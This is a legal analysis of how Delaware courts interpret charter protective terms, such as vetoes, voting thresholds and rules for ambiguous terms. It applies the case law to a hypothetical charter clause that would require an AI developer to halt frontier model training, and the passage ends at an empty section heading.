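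Gunderson weakened his case at the hearing by conceding that the company could have moved to Nevada by merger without a two-thirds vote. He then had to explain why a conversion should be treated differently from a merger, although the legislature had already linked the two. Until 2022, a conversion required the consent of every share. When the legislature lowered the requirement to a majority, it added section 266(k), which extends older charter restrictions on mergers to conversions. The section did not help Gunderson because Article X did not restrict mergers. It also applies only to companies incorporated before August 1, 2022, so it excludes any AI developer founded later.

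Fioravanti wrote that drafters must use clear, express language if they want a restriction tied to one section of the DGCL to carry over to another. His ruling is therefore a serious warning that a company might escape a halt clause, through a conversion or merger, for example. It is less relevant to what the company must do while the clause is in force, because no section of the DGCL covers training AI models.

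### What "expressly" required of Tilray

Three weeks later, in *Salama v. Simon*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) considered a voting term that closely copied the statute. Tilray Brands wanted to raise its authorized common stock from 1.198 billion to 1.416 billion shares. Its charter provided that the number "may be increased" by a majority of the voting power of all outstanding shares. Tilray planned to use the easier test in section 242(d), which the legislature had added in 2023. That test requires only that a listed company get more votes for an increase than against it, unless its charter "expressly" requires otherwise. With the usual quorum, about 25.1% of the shares could be enough.

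The defendants argued that a charter had to refer to section 242(d) to opt out of it. Laster disagreed. He reviewed how the DGCL uses "expressly", "specifically" and "explicitly" and concluded that these terms require a charter to address a subject in words, so that a court does not have to infer it. One of his examples was section 102(d), which sets a "clearly and explicitly" standard for outside facts. On his reading, a halt clause with an outside trigger has to state how the trigger works, but it does not need special wording.

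He also rejected the argument that "may be increased" was too weak to impose a requirement. If a company may do something only in a specified way, it has to do it that way.

Tilray won anyway. Its charter term could be read as a separate voting requirement. But its wording closely followed an option in section 242(b)(2) that lets a company avoid an extra class vote, so the term could also be read as serving only that purpose. Laster found both readings reasonable, which made section 242(d) ambiguous as applied to Tilray. He resolved the ambiguity by relying on the official synopsis of the 2023 bill, the bill's aim of making share increases easier, and Tilray's adoption of the term in 2018. He warned that the result might differ for a term written after 2023 or one that followed the statute less closely.

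Laster considered a presumption in favor of stockholders' voting rights, citing *Centaur*, but found that it could help either side. One reading favored the stockholders who wanted the share increase, and the other favored those who opposed it or did not vote. A dispute over a training halt could raise the same difficulty if some stockholders wanted training to continue and others had bought their shares because of the halt.

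### Stream TV and the veto over a failing company

The Delaware Supreme Court read a restriction more generously in *Stream TV*. Stream was developing screens that show 3D images without glasses and had earned no revenue in eleven years. The brothers Mathu and Raja Rajan controlled it with their parents, mainly through Class B shares with ten votes each. By the end of February 2020, Stream had defaulted on its secured debt, which was backed by all of its assets. In May, a committee of outside directors agreed to transfer those assets to SeeCubic, a new company that the creditors would set up. In return, the creditors would cancel the debt.

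Stream's charter required the approval of a majority of the Class B shares for any "sale, lease or other disposition" of all or substantially all of its assets. The Court of Chancery held that the transfer did not need that approval. It read the clause as parallel to section 271 of the DGCL, which requires a stockholder vote when a company sells, leases or exchanges substantially all of its assets. It then found a common-law exception to section 271 for insolvent companies and applied the same exception to the charter. The court reasoned that if the drafters had wanted a vote before secured creditors could take the assets, they should have referred to that kind of transaction.

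Valihura, writing for a court of five, reversed. She saw no need to use section 271 as a guide to the charter, because the drafters had chosen the broader words "other disposition" where the statute has "exchange". She consulted six dictionaries, whose definitions of "disposition" included transferring property and settling a matter, and the deal with SeeCubic did both. SeeCubic argued that the words had to mean something like a sale or lease because they appeared in a list with those terms, but Valihura found them clear without relying on the list. She also said that section 271 has no exception for insolvent companies, although the Class B vote did not depend on this.

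The Rajans thus kept a veto over a deal between a company that could not pay its debts and the creditors to whom it had pledged all its assets. Valihura did not start from a presumption against the veto or narrow the clause because the result was inconvenient. She accepted that "other disposition" must have some limits but did not define them.

Fioravanti reconciled *Stream TV* with his own ruling by comparing each charter with the statute. He wrote that Stream's wording differed materially from section 271, while nothing in Article X differed in that way from section 242. This is correct but incomplete, because the general words in Stream's clause were enough even though they did not mention creditors or foreclosure. Article X likewise did not mention conversions.

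A fuller explanation is that Stream's clause described a result, the company parting with its assets, and "other disposition" covered many ways of reaching it. Article X instead listed things a company can do to a particular document, and section 242 already governed those actions. Courts had also been telling drafters since *Avatex* which words would extend such a list to mergers, so leaving them out looked deliberate. A duty to stop training is closer to Stream's clause because it describes conduct in general words and has no counterpart in the statute.

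### The board's default power

A company resisting a halt would probably rely first on the board's default power to manage the company under section 141(a). In one opinion, the Court of Chancery collects the Delaware Supreme Court's descriptions of management by the board, including "cardinal precept" and "bedrock". The company could argue that board management, like majority rule, is important enough that a charter must use clear words to limit it.

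A 1957 Delaware Supreme Court opinion, available on Justia, would also help the company. The court said the need for clear expression was especially strong because the preferred holders claimed an "extraordinary right" to dividends that built up before the company issued their stock. A power to shut down a company's main line of work is arguably more extraordinary.

The other is *KFC National Council v. KFC Corp.* (2011), which the law firm Morris James summarizes in *Court of Chancery Explains Charter Interpretation Rules*. If, and only if, a court finds a charter ambiguous, it presumes that stockholders keep the decisions they usually make, and a board or stockholder who claims unusual powers has to spell them out. Deciding when a company stops training is an unusual power for a stockholder.

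The statute gives the company less support. Section 141(a) lets the charter provide otherwise and does not use the word "expressly". Laster included the section in a long list of DGCL sections that let a charter change a default rule, and he found no pattern in which ones had such an adverb. A halt also does not raise the concern in *Centaur*, because it does not let a minority of stockholders outvote a majority. In *Stream TV*, the court gave the restriction its plain meaning even though a committee of the board had approved the transfer under its ordinary authority.

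Valihura also cited *Jones Apparel Group v. Maxwell Shoe Co.* (2004), which involved a direct limit on a board. The parties disputed who could set the record date, which determines which stockholders may take part in a decision. The Court of Chancery read Maxwell's charter as taking that power from the board. It refused to add an exception because the drafters could have copied the statute's wording but did not. Setting a record date is a minor power compared with deciding whether to train a model, but the court would use the same method to read a limit on either.

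The Moelis litigation also suggests that judges need not be suspicious of a term merely because it limits the board. According to *Rethinking Shareholder Contracting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), the Court of Chancery objected to how Moelis obtained his powers, in private negotiations with a board he effectively controlled, and not to the shift of authority itself. A charter amendment requires wider stockholder input, and section 122(18) of the DGCL now allows such arrangements even by private contract.

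Section 141(a) therefore helps the company most when the halt clause does not assign a decision to anyone, because the board then has a natural claim to it. If the clause clearly takes a decision away from the board, the section's own exception applies.

### The comparison with restrictive covenants

A company could also compare a halt to a restrictive covenant, such as a promise not to build on a piece of land or not to work for a competitor, because both stop someone from doing something otherwise lawful. Veasey associated such covenants with "strict construction" in a footnote in *Avatex*. A judge who accepted the comparison might therefore give "training" the narrowest meaning the word allows.

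The usual reasons for reading covenants strictly do not fit a charter well. A covenant on land can bind owners long after the people who wanted it are gone, and a covenant on work can keep a person from earning a living. A corporation, however, gets its powers from the same document that would limit them, and its board and stockholders can amend that document. Section 102(b)(1) also allows limits on corporate powers. Walsh, Fioravanti and Laster all interpreted charter restrictions without treating them as covenants, so the argument for applying the covenant rule to charters has the least support in the cases. Walsh came closest to strict construction, but his aim was to protect majority rule.

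### An ordinary reading

A stockholder enforcing the halt would answer that a charter is a contract and that the halt, as one of its terms, should be given its plain meaning. The best authority for this is the Supreme Court's decision in *Stream TV*, but it applies only by analogy. The Class B veto in that case applied to a single transaction, and the holders could lift it by consenting, while a halt might stop a company's main business for years. None of these decisions interpreted a training halt or any other charter term ordering a company to stop a line of work.

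The cases nonetheless support an ordinary reading of the duty to stop better than they support either a presumption for the board or strict construction. They also suggest that a court could apply different standards to different parts of the same clause:

| Part of a halt clause | Default it displaces | Closest decision | What the words must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to stop training | The board manages the business | *Stream TV* | Cover the conduct in their ordinary meaning |
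| Higher vote to amend the clause | A majority decides | *Centaur* | Leave no doubt, or majority rule applies |
| Protection against a merger or conversion | Each transaction has its own voting rule | *The Trade Desk* | Expressly extend to that kind of transaction |
| Veto for one class of stock | All shares are equal | *Avatex* | Clearly express the special right |

An ordinary reading of a halt clause may still be a narrow one. For Fioravanti, the text of a charter includes the surrounding provisions, the DGCL (which section 394 makes part of every charter), and the case law that courts expect drafters to know. A halt clause has almost none of that background, so much more would depend on its own words. Valihura found broadly consistent definitions of "disposition" in six dictionaries, but dictionaries would give a judge much less help with "frontier training." If two reasonable meanings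 remained, the company could return to its argument that the board decides.

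## How have Delaware courts read protective terms since Avatex?

Since 1998, many of the Delaware disputes over protective terms have involved companies that were short of money or in the middle of a sale. The company wanted to act without the consent of an investor who held a veto, so its lawyers looked for a method that the charter did not mention. Other disputes were about the exact meaning of one phrase, or about a right that did not appear in the charter. The investors lost most of these cases, though some won on one point and lost on another.

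### Routes the clause did not name

Juniper Financial, a credit card company, needed new capital in 2002. The venture capital firm Benchmark had invested $25 million in Juniper's early preferred stock. Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) had since invested $145 million in stock that ranked ahead of Benchmark's, and it could choose six of the eleven directors. Only CIBC was willing to invest another $50 million, and it wanted a new series of senior stock in return. Juniper's charter required the junior preferred holders' consent to "materially adversely change" their rights or to "authorize or issue" stock that ranked equal to or ahead of theirs.

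Juniper first considered a charter amendment, but when it realized that the junior holders could block one, it arranged for a new subsidiary to merge into it instead. Juniper would survive the merger with a new charter that authorized the senior stock and cut the junior holders' liquidation preference (the amount they would collect ahead of common holders if the company closed) from about $115 million to $15 million. After CIBC bought its new shares, the junior holders' stake in the equity would drop from about 29% to 7%.

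In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (2002), Vice Chancellor Noble declined to stop the merger. The clause on adverse changes closely followed section 242(b)(2), so he read it as covering only charter amendments, as in *Warner*. Benchmark had a better argument under the clause on senior stock, which did not resemble the statute or distinguish between ways of authorizing senior stock. Noble called this argument "appealing and rational" but rejected it. The drafters had written the charter after *Avatex*, and a neighboring clause restricted some mergers, so they could have mentioned mergers here too. In a footnote, he wrote that a court's drafting advice is normally optional, but that preferred holders may find little safety unless they follow the *Avatex* wording closely.

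Noble read the word "issue" in the same clause much more generously. Juniper planned to issue the senior shares after the merger, under a separate purchase agreement, so the case law on mergers did not apply. He gave the word its plain meaning and held that the junior holders were entitled to a vote. Benchmark still lost, because CIBC could waive that vote unless the waiver would "diminish or alter" the junior holders' liquidation preference or "other financial or economic rights". Noble found this exception ambiguous. He resolved the doubt against Benchmark because it was relying on the exception and had the burden of proof, as the party seeking a preliminary injunction (a temporary order before trial). The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2003, and Business Law Today calls this kind of loss "being 'Benchmarked'".

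The ruling on authorization is hard to reconcile with *Stream TV*, in which a general description of a result was enough to create a veto. The best explanation is that by 2002 courts had told drafters in a long line of cases to mention mergers. There is no comparable line of cases on the word "training", so Noble's treatment of "issue" is the better guide to how a judge would read a duty to stop.

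A clause can also fail to cover an act because it names a different actor. ION Geophysical, which makes equipment for seismic surveys, needed the consent of the investment firm Fletcher International to "permit any Subsidiary" to "issue or sell" the subsidiary's own securities outside the ION group. In 2009, ION agreed to form a joint venture in which China National Petroleum would own 51%. ION set up a subsidiary called INOVA and took all of its shares. In March 2010, ION itself sold 51% of the shares to China National without asking Fletcher.

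In *Fletcher International, Ltd. v. Ion Geophysical Corporation, et al*, Strine (2011) dismissed Fletcher's claim because the clause covered sales by a subsidiary and the seller was the parent. He reached this result even while assuming that ION had deliberately structured the deal to avoid the consent right. Fletcher wanted him to look at the deal's economic substance, but Strine answered that Fletcher was doing so selectively. In substance, INOVA was always going to belong mostly to China National, so on that view it was never ION's subsidiary and the clause never applied. This is a good answer, but it depends on the unusual facts. Strine's broader reason was that sophisticated parties are bound by the terms they agreed to.

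Fletcher did better when a subsidiary issued the security. Another ION subsidiary issued a promissory note, a written promise to repay a loan, which the lender could convert into common stock. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Preferred Stockholder Consent Rights* (2010), the Court of Chancery found that this probably violated Fletcher's right to consent to "any security" but refused an injunction because of the balance of hardships. The Race to the Bottom's *When Does a Promissory Note Become a Security?* reports that in 2012 the court held that one note was a security and that issuing it violated Fletcher's right.

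Fletcher received damages. Potter Anderson's *Fletcher Int'l., Ltd. v. ION Geophysical Corp* describes how the court calculated them in December 2013 by estimating how much ION would have paid for Fletcher's consent in a hypothetical negotiation. That remedy is sensible for an investor whose veto was worth money, but it would do little for the people a training halt was meant to protect. The refusal of an injunction is also a warning. Noble likewise found that the hardships favored Juniper, which expected to fall below its regulators' capital standard within weeks. An AI developer could make a similar argument about the cost of stopping a training run, even if the clause clearly applied.

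Companies can also wait until the shares that carry a veto no longer exist. In *Greenmont Capital Partners I v. Mary's Gone Crackers* (2012), holders of the Series B preferred stock could have blocked a charter amendment in a separate vote. The company amended its charter after all of its preferred stock had converted into common stock under a mandatory conversion term. The Court of Chancery held that the Series B protections did not apply, because the conversion had extinguished the shares. Chancellor McCormick relied on that decision in *Alcon Research, LLC v. Aurion Biotech, Inc.* (2025), a dispute over a much larger veto.

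### Aurion's reverse split

Aurion Biotech was developing a cell therapy for a disease of the cornea. In 2022, it arranged to raise $110 million by selling Series C preferred stock. Deerfield Management, a healthcare investor, agreed to buy half of the series, and Alcon, an eye-care company, agreed to buy about 36%. Any holder of more than a third of the series could block certain acts, so both investors had a veto. Deerfield had negotiated the terms, but it did not realize until mid-2023 that Alcon also had a veto, and it later called this a mistake.

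By October 2024, Aurion's board wanted an initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public, but Alcon's directors objected. Alcon had no veto over the IPO. If the offering raised at least $90 million at $15.04 or more per share, the charter would automatically convert all preferred stock into common. But Aurion did not have enough authorized shares (shares its charter allowed it to issue), and it needed Series C consent to authorize more. Alcon sued.

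Aurion dropped the plan to authorize more shares and instead did a reverse stock split, combining every 1.395 shares of common stock into one. Companies often reduce their authorized shares at the same time, but Aurion deliberately kept the number at 33,185,455. The split therefore freed about seven million shares for the IPO.

The charter barred Aurion from changing the number of authorized shares without Series C consent, "either directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise". The drafters had used a version of the *Avatex* phrase and added "indirectly". Alcon argued that "indirectly" covered anything that served the same function as an increase, because the clause was meant to keep the capital structure fixed and protect investors from dilution, a reduction in their percentage of the company.

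McCormick ruled for Aurion because the number of authorized shares was the same before and after the split. The DGCL also treats combining issued shares and changing the authorized number as different acts. Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, she would not equate them merely because their effects were similar. The *Avatex* phrase extended Alcon's veto to more ways of changing the authorized number, but not to other acts that made room for new shares.

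Alcon also relied on a clause that required consent for Aurion to "purchase or redeem" or "acquire" its own shares. It argued that Aurion had acquired about seven million shares that it could now sell. McCormick called this "a decent argument", but held that the split had reclassified existing shares and that Aurion had not gained any. She added that if a reverse split counted as an acquisition, nearly insolvent companies could not use one, as they often do to stay listed on a stock exchange. Aurion had also paid cash to stockholders who would otherwise have received a fraction of a share. She held that Aurion had canceled those fractions rather than bought them, a distinction she called "subtle, but dispositive".

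Alcon's last objection was that Aurion would have to adopt a new charter when it went public, and that Alcon's veto covered charter amendments. McCormick answered that the preferred stock would convert first, as in *Greenmont*, so there would be no Series C left to vote. Letting Alcon block the IPO would also let it prevent a conversion that was meant to be mandatory.

McCormick wrote that she had to construe the veto strictly, quoting *Waggoner* for that rule. She then quoted *Avatex* without mentioning that Veasey had disapproved there of the label "strict construction". The label probably made no difference to the ruling on authorized shares, because their number had not changed. It may have mattered more for the rulings on "acquire" and the fractions, where Alcon's reading was at least plausible.

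The rule that restrictions must be clear helped Alcon on another issue. Alcon had asked for a limit on its own voting power to avoid an accounting problem, and in 2022 it signed a proxy, an agreement that let Aurion's executives vote any shares Alcon held above 19% of the company. By October 2024, Alcon owned about 40%, and it revoked the proxy. Aurion argued that Alcon needed Aurion's consent. McCormick ruled for Alcon because Delaware courts presume that a contract does not take away voting rights, and a proxy is revocable unless the stockholder expressly makes it irrevocable. Another section of the same agreement created an "Irrevocable Proxy", so the parties knew how to write one.

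### Words and numbers taken exactly

Exact wording can also hurt someone who never held the right in dispute. The Aegis case depended on the difference between consenting to a merger and voting on it, and Holland added that even a consent expressed by casting votes would not have been a statutory vote. The ruling did not affect the Series B holder's veto, but Matulich, who had held only common stock, lost the case.

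In *Alta Berkeley v. Omneon* (2012), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Term Sheets*, the Delaware Supreme Court interpreted a phrase meant to prevent evasion. Harmonic had agreed to buy Omneon, another technology company, for about $190 million in cash and $120 million in stock. Omneon's charter entitled preferred holders to their liquidation preference in a "Liquidation Event", which included the merger. The preference for Series C-1 holders was $28.78 per share, compared with about $11.10 from the merger.

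Most of the other preferred holders would earn more from the merger as common stockholders. The charter let holders of a majority of the preferred stock convert nearly all the preferred into common, and they did so just before the merger on September 15, 2010. The Series C-1 holders together lost about $5.5 million. They argued that the conversion was part of the Liquidation Event because the charter's definition covered a "series of related transactions" and Omneon admitted that the conversion was related to and integral to the merger.

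Justice Jacobs held that the phrase covered only transactions in which the buyer gained voting power, and Harmonic had gained none in the conversion. The phrase was meant to stop a buyer from avoiding the payment by, for example, buying 49% of the company and then another 2%. He also relied on a passage beginning "provided, however" that let one other series, the A-2.2, opt out of a conversion tied to a Liquidation Event. That exception would have been unnecessary if every series already had the same protection. The case is weaker evidence about deliberate evasion, because the Series C-1 holders did not claim that Omneon or Harmonic had used the conversion unfairly to avoid paying them.

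Courts apply numerical thresholds just as exactly. Open Casebook also includes a 2009 decision about Amazon's preferred stock in Basis Technology, which Amazon could convert into common stock at a price that would improve if Basis issued new shares for less than $1.36. Basis twice sold shares for $1.39, and Amazon alleged that Basis had chosen that price to avoid the adjustment. Noble dismissed the claim because the parties had agreed on a specific threshold and Basis had stayed above it. In the same way, a training halt that applied above a fixed amount of computing power would probably not cover a run just below that amount.

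In *Kim v. FemtoMetrix* (August 2025), the judge applied the same approach to a voting agreement among stockholders rather than a charter. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the agreement gave Avaco, a Korean investor in the semiconductor equipment company FemtoMetrix, the right to choose one director. Avaco chose Charles Kim, one of its employees. After Avaco and Kim sued the company, other stockholders removed Kim, and no one else, by amending the agreement to exclude "Conflicted Directors", a term that included anyone who worked for a business in commercial litigation with FemtoMetrix.

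The agreement let the other stockholders make such a change without Avaco's consent if it applied to all investors "in the same fashion". Vice Chancellor Will upheld the amendment because its criteria were objective and covered every investor. She wrote that "equal application . . . is not the same as equal effect". Avaco could also veto changes to the section that gave it a director, but the amendment changed the sections on qualifications and removal, which the veto did not cover. By the same reasoning, a charter that protects only the duty to halt from easy amendment might leave the company free to rewrite the definition of "frontier training".

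### Waivers and rights missing from the text

The demand for clarity does not always favor the company. In *Ford Holdings*, decided a year before *Avatex*, a finance subsidiary of Ford Motor Company used a merger to cash out its preferred stockholders. Delaware's appraisal statute lets stockholders who object to certain mergers ask a judge to determine the fair value of their shares. The company argued that the terms of the stock had already set that value.

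*In Re the Appraisal of Ford Holdings, Inc. Preferred Stock* (Allen, 1997) reached different results for two types of stock. The terms of the cumulative preferred stock gave holders $100,000 a share plus unpaid dividends in a cash merger, "and no more". That was clear enough to prevent them from seeking more in court. Holders of the auction preferred stock, whose dividend rate the company reset by auction, could still seek more. Their terms mentioned a similar amount only in a section on voting, which denied them a class vote on a merger if they received that amount.

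Allen accepted that the drafters might have meant this as the full price, but he would not infer that the holders had given up a statutory right. He also read the ambiguity against the company, which could have written the term more clearly. The default favored the holders here, so the company needed clear language to change it, whereas in *Benchmark* it was the holders who needed clear language.

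By contrast, in *Cecilian Partners*, two investors claimed a right that had once existed in writing. They had bought preferred units in a Pennsylvania software company when it was a limited liability company (LLC), a type of business that runs under an operating agreement instead of a charter. The agreement barred the company from diluting the preferred units as a group below 20% of the company, a minimum later raised to 25%. In 2021, the LLC merged into a Pennsylvania corporation whose charter had no such term. The corporation moved to Delaware in 2022 and raised $12.7 million from a new investor in 2023, which left the two investors with about 3% between them, down from 7.5%.

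In *Cecilian Partners, Inc. v. Company Fifteen, LLC* (March 17, 2026), Vice Chancellor David ruled that the investors' stock carried no protection against dilution, because a stock preference has to come from the charter and this charter did not contain one. She wrote that the analysis should end there, but she also addressed the investors' attempts to connect their old right to the new company. They relied on two Pennsylvania cases from the 1950s to argue that nobody could remove the right without their consent. She held that those cases did not apply to mergers.

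The investors also cited the DGCL section on conversions, under which a company's "debts, liabilities and duties" remain in force when it becomes a Delaware corporation. David followed a 1940 Delaware Supreme Court decision that limited nearly identical words in the merger statute to obligations owed to outsiders, excluding rights that come from owning stock. The investors said the founder had believed their protection survived the merger, but David held that his belief would not matter even if they could prove it.

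One of the two also had a side letter, a separate agreement that the founder had signed. It barred diluting the preferred units "to less than an aggregate 20%". The investor argued that this preserved its own 7% stake. David held that "aggregate" referred to the preferred holders as a group, and the investor had not claimed that the group's share fell below 20%. She did not decide whether the letter bound the corporation.

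*Cecilian* matters to AI developers because some of them have changed their legal form as they grew. A halt in an LLC's operating agreement could disappear in the same way if the LLC merged into a corporation and nobody copied the halt into the new charter.

### The decisions side by side

These results do not show how often protective terms work, because people rarely go to trial over a clause both sides understand the same way. The cases mostly involve doubtful clauses or acts just outside clear ones. Two of the losing cases still offer evidence that clear clauses affect what companies do. Juniper gave up on a simple amendment because the junior holders could block it, and Aurion dropped its plan to authorize more shares after Alcon sued. In each case the clause stopped the act it named, and the company then found another way to get what it wanted.

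| Company and year | Clause | Act in dispute | Result | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper, 2002 | Vote on authorizing senior stock | Authorizing it by merger | No vote | No reference to such a merger |
| Juniper, 2002 | Vote on issuing senior stock | Issuing it after the merger | Vote required, but CIBC could waive it | "Issue"; "financial or economic rights" |
| ION, 2011 | Consent before a subsidiary issues or sells its stock | Parent sells the subsidiary's stock | No consent needed | "Permit any Subsidiary" |
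| ION, 2012 | Same clause | Subsidiary issues a note | Breach | "Any security" |
| Mary's Gone Crackers, 2012 | Series B vote on charter changes | Amendment after conversion | No vote | Mandatory conversion term |
| Aurion, 2025 | Consent to change the number of authorized shares | Reverse split | No consent needed | "Number of authorized shares" |
| Aegis, 2008 | "Approval and consent" to mergers | Short-form merger | No statutory vote | "No voting rights" |
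| Omneon, 2012 | Payment in a Liquidation Event | Conversion just before a merger | No payment | "Series of related transactions"; "provided, however" |
| FemtoMetrix, 2025 (voting agreement) | Changes must treat investors alike | Rule that removed one director | Valid | "In the same fashion" |
| Ford Holdings, 1997 (cumulative stock) | Set price in a cash merger | Holders seek more in court | Price fixed | "And no more" |
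| Ford Holdings, 1997 (auction stock) | No class vote if holders receive a set price | Holders seek more in court | Claim allowed | No clear limit on the price |
| Cecilian, 2026 | Limit on dilution in an old LLC agreement | New share issue | No protection | Nothing in the charter |

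## What does a court do when a charter term is ambiguous or silent?

Delaware judges treat an ambiguous charter term differently from a missing one. A term is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable meanings. The judge then looks again at the rest of the document and at how drafters usually write such terms, and turns to outside evidence if any would help. The judge uses a tie-breaking rule only if doubt remains. If the charter has no term on the subject, the judge can add one under the implied covenant of good faith, but rarely does.

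Delaware courts have two tie-breaking rules for stock terms, and they can favor opposite sides. Under contra proferentem, the court reads an ambiguity against the drafter, usually the company. Under the clear-expression rule, the court recognizes an investor's special right only if the charter states it clearly, so the company usually wins.

### Context and settled usage

In 1994 Kaiser Aluminum issued preferred stock called PRIDES, which would convert into common stock, share for share, at the end of 1997. In 1996 the company decided to replace each common share with 0.33 of a share with a full vote and 0.67 of a share with a tenth of a vote. It planned to give the PRIDES holders the same mix when their stock converted. Two holders sued, arguing that the company owed them the old common stock, with a full vote on every share.

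The parties disagreed about what the capitalized phrase "Common Stock" meant in an anti-dilution term, which adjusts a conversion right when the company changes its common stock. If Kaiser issued "common stock" by reclassifying its "Common Stock", the holders would get the number of shares of "Common Stock" they would have owned if they had converted earlier. The plaintiffs said "Common Stock" meant the old stock and "common stock" meant the new. Kaiser said "Common Stock" covered whatever had replaced the old stock.

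In *Kaiser Alum. Corp. v. Matheson*, Veasey (1996) compared Kaiser's anti-dilution term with others that served the same purpose. Kaiser's merger term provided for the "kind and amount of securities" that common holders would receive, which was what the company wanted the anti-dilution term to mean. A 1971 model form used much the same words for a reclassification. A 1983 model closely resembled Kaiser's anti-dilution term, but it provided for "capital stock" and ended with a paragraph, absent from Kaiser's term, on dividing the conversion price between two classes of shares. Veasey wrote that companies do not have to follow model forms, but that a drafter who borrows one and omits key language can make the result hard to interpret.

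The comparison showed that Kaiser could easily have written what it said it meant, but that did not prove the holders right. The judge did not find their reading completely satisfying either, and he still found the term "hopelessly unclear" after reading it in context.

### Evidence from outside the charter

When an ordinary contract is ambiguous, the judge would look at drafts and negotiations. This works when both sides helped write the text. In *Eagle Industries v. DeVilbiss Health Care* (1997), for example, two businesses on an equal footing had negotiated a clause, so its history could show what both understood it to mean.

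People who buy stock usually have no part in negotiating its terms and never see a record of the talks. Veasey refused to consider evidence of the negotiations in the Kaiser case, partly because it would show at most what the company and its underwriter (the firm that helps a company sell its securities) thought. He was also concerned that if courts investigated who had drafted what in each case, identical words in different charters could be given different meanings.

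Two years later he applied the same reasoning to a partnership that owned most of a fabric maker. About 1,850 investors had signed its partnership agreement. The general partner, which ran the business, wanted to amend the agreement so that investors could cash out or take shares directly. Some investors sued, arguing that any such amendment first needed an opinion from a lawyer the investors had chosen. The general partner replied that this condition applied only to amendments that investors proposed, and it cited the offering memorandum it had sent to people before they invested.

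Veasey (1998), in *SI Management LP v. Wininger*, held that the memorandum was probably inadmissible. He reasoned that outside evidence is "an incomplete guide" unless it bears on the intent of all the contracting parties, and these investors seemed to have received a take-it-or-leave-it offer. He told the trial court to check whether the plaintiffs had negotiated the disputed terms. If they had, the drafting history could be admitted.

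Chancellor Strine later read a similar charter more favorably to preferred stockholders. The investment bank Morgan Joseph had sold preferred stock in 2001, and its charter required it to buy the stock back at $100 a share on July 1, 2011. Six months before that date, the bank merged with another firm, and some holders asked the court to value their shares. The bank argued that it had to pay the $100 only if it had "Excess Cash". In *Shiftan v. Morgan Joseph Holdings, Inc*, Strine (2012) found the text clear enough to reject this argument. The charter applied the cash condition to optional buybacks but not to automatic ones. The bank added the condition to the term on automatic buybacks when it wrote a new charter for the merged company.

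Strine then explained why the holders would have won even if the text had been ambiguous. The bank's marketing material had described the 2011 payment under the heading "Redemption At Maturity" and mentioned a shortage of cash only when discussing optional buybacks. He called this "very powerful" evidence because the bank had written the material and the buyers had read it.

The two judges may have differed because of who was using the document. Morgan Joseph's investors were holding the company to its own sales pitch, while the general partner wanted to use its sales pitch to clear up terms it had drafted unclearly. Secrecy does not explain the difference, because the general partner's investors had also received their memorandum before they signed. The line between public and private evidence is also not perfectly firm. Strine noted that in *Airgas v. Air Products* (2010) the Delaware Supreme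 Court had accepted evidence of what a company's managers believed their charter meant.

The Court of Chancery has held that the clear-expression rule does not exclude such evidence. Spanish Broadcasting System, a US broadcaster, had agreed not to "incur" any "Indebtedness" during certain periods without the consent of its Series B preferred holders. In 2017 it defaulted on its senior notes and signed an agreement with the noteholders. The Series B holders sued, arguing in part that the unpaid interest building up on the notes counted as new indebtedness.

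They inferred this from an exception. Outside the restricted periods, the company could take on "Permitted Debt", which included "the accrual of interest". They reasoned that if accruing interest was a permitted kind of debt then, it had to be a forbidden kind during the restricted periods. The company pointed to the definition of Indebtedness, which counted interest only when it was "more than 30 days past due".

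In its August 2018 *Cedarview* opinion, the Court of Chancery found the term ambiguous because it thought the company's reading sensible but could not rule out the holders' reading. The 30-day phrase appeared in a sentence about measuring the amount of debt, after the definition of what counted as debt. The court had already asked both sides what should follow if the term was ambiguous. The holders wanted the court to apply contra proferentem, and the company wanted it to apply the clear-expression rule.

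The court held that both lines of cases allowed it to look at evidence first, which might include how the company marketed the Series B stock. It would apply a tie-breaker only if the evidence did not settle the meaning, so the holders' claim for breach of contract survived the company's motion to dismiss. When a term is ambiguous, even a plaintiff with the less natural reading may get far enough to demand the company's documents.

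### Reading doubt against the drafter

In the Kaiser case, context did not settle the term's meaning and evidence of the negotiations could not be used, so Veasey read the term against the company. He reasoned that a company selling securities is better able than its investors to clarify a doubtful term before anyone sues, and should therefore bear the consequences of leaving it unclear. A court should give effect to investors' reasonable expectations when reading such a term. The Supreme Court upheld a preliminary injunction against the share plan.

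Veasey warned that contra proferentem, the rule that ambiguous terms are read against the drafter, was a "last resort". Stock terms are complex and take effort to understand, and a judge should not use the rule to avoid that effort. In the partnership case, he compared investors to people who buy insurance. Both normally have to accept the wording or go elsewhere, so the seller should bear the consequences of confusing terms.

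The Delaware Supreme Court used the rule again in a dispute over a German bank. In 2006 Commerzbank sold securities to the public through two Delaware entities. If the bank paid anything on "Parity Securities", it also had to pay these investors. In 2009 Commerzbank took over Dresdner Bank, including an obligation to make payments on certificates that Dresdner had issued. Commerzbank soon needed help from the German government, which made it stop paying the 2006 investors for a time, but it kept paying on the Dresdner certificates. The investors' trustee argued that the certificates were Parity Securities, so Commerzbank should have paid the investors too.

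The definition covered preference shares, "other instruments" that counted as a certain kind of bank capital, and "any other instrument" of the bank's affiliates "subject to any guarantee or support agreement". The Dresdner certificates were the right kind of capital but had no guarantee, so they met the definition if the words about a guarantee applied only to the affiliates' instruments, but not if those words applied to everything in the list.

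Jacobs (2013), in *The Bank of New York Mellon v. Commerzbank Capital Funding Trust II*, first applied the usual preference for readings that leave no word redundant, but both sides' readings failed this test. The bank's reading made "other instruments" redundant, because the words about affiliates already covered anything with a guarantee, and the trustee's made "preference shares" redundant, because a preference share is also an instrument. The trustee's reading was somewhat more natural, but the bank's was still reasonable, so the definition was ambiguous.

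The investors had no part in the drafting, so evidence about it would have shown only the bank's side. Jacobs therefore considered what the investors could reasonably have expected. The bank had told regulators that the Dresdner certificates were Parity Securities, and in November 2009 an employee told an investor the same about one group of the certificates. The Supreme Court ruled for the trustee.

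The bank made these statements more than three years after the 2006 sale, so they are weak evidence of what buyers expected when they paid. They are better evidence that the trustee's reading was reasonable, because the bank had adopted that reading before it had a reason not to. Section 151(a)'s requirement that a charter expressly state stock rights also did not apply, because the document was an LLC's operating agreement. Jacobs therefore did not have to reconcile contra proferentem with the clear-expression rule.

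### When the tie-breakers conflict

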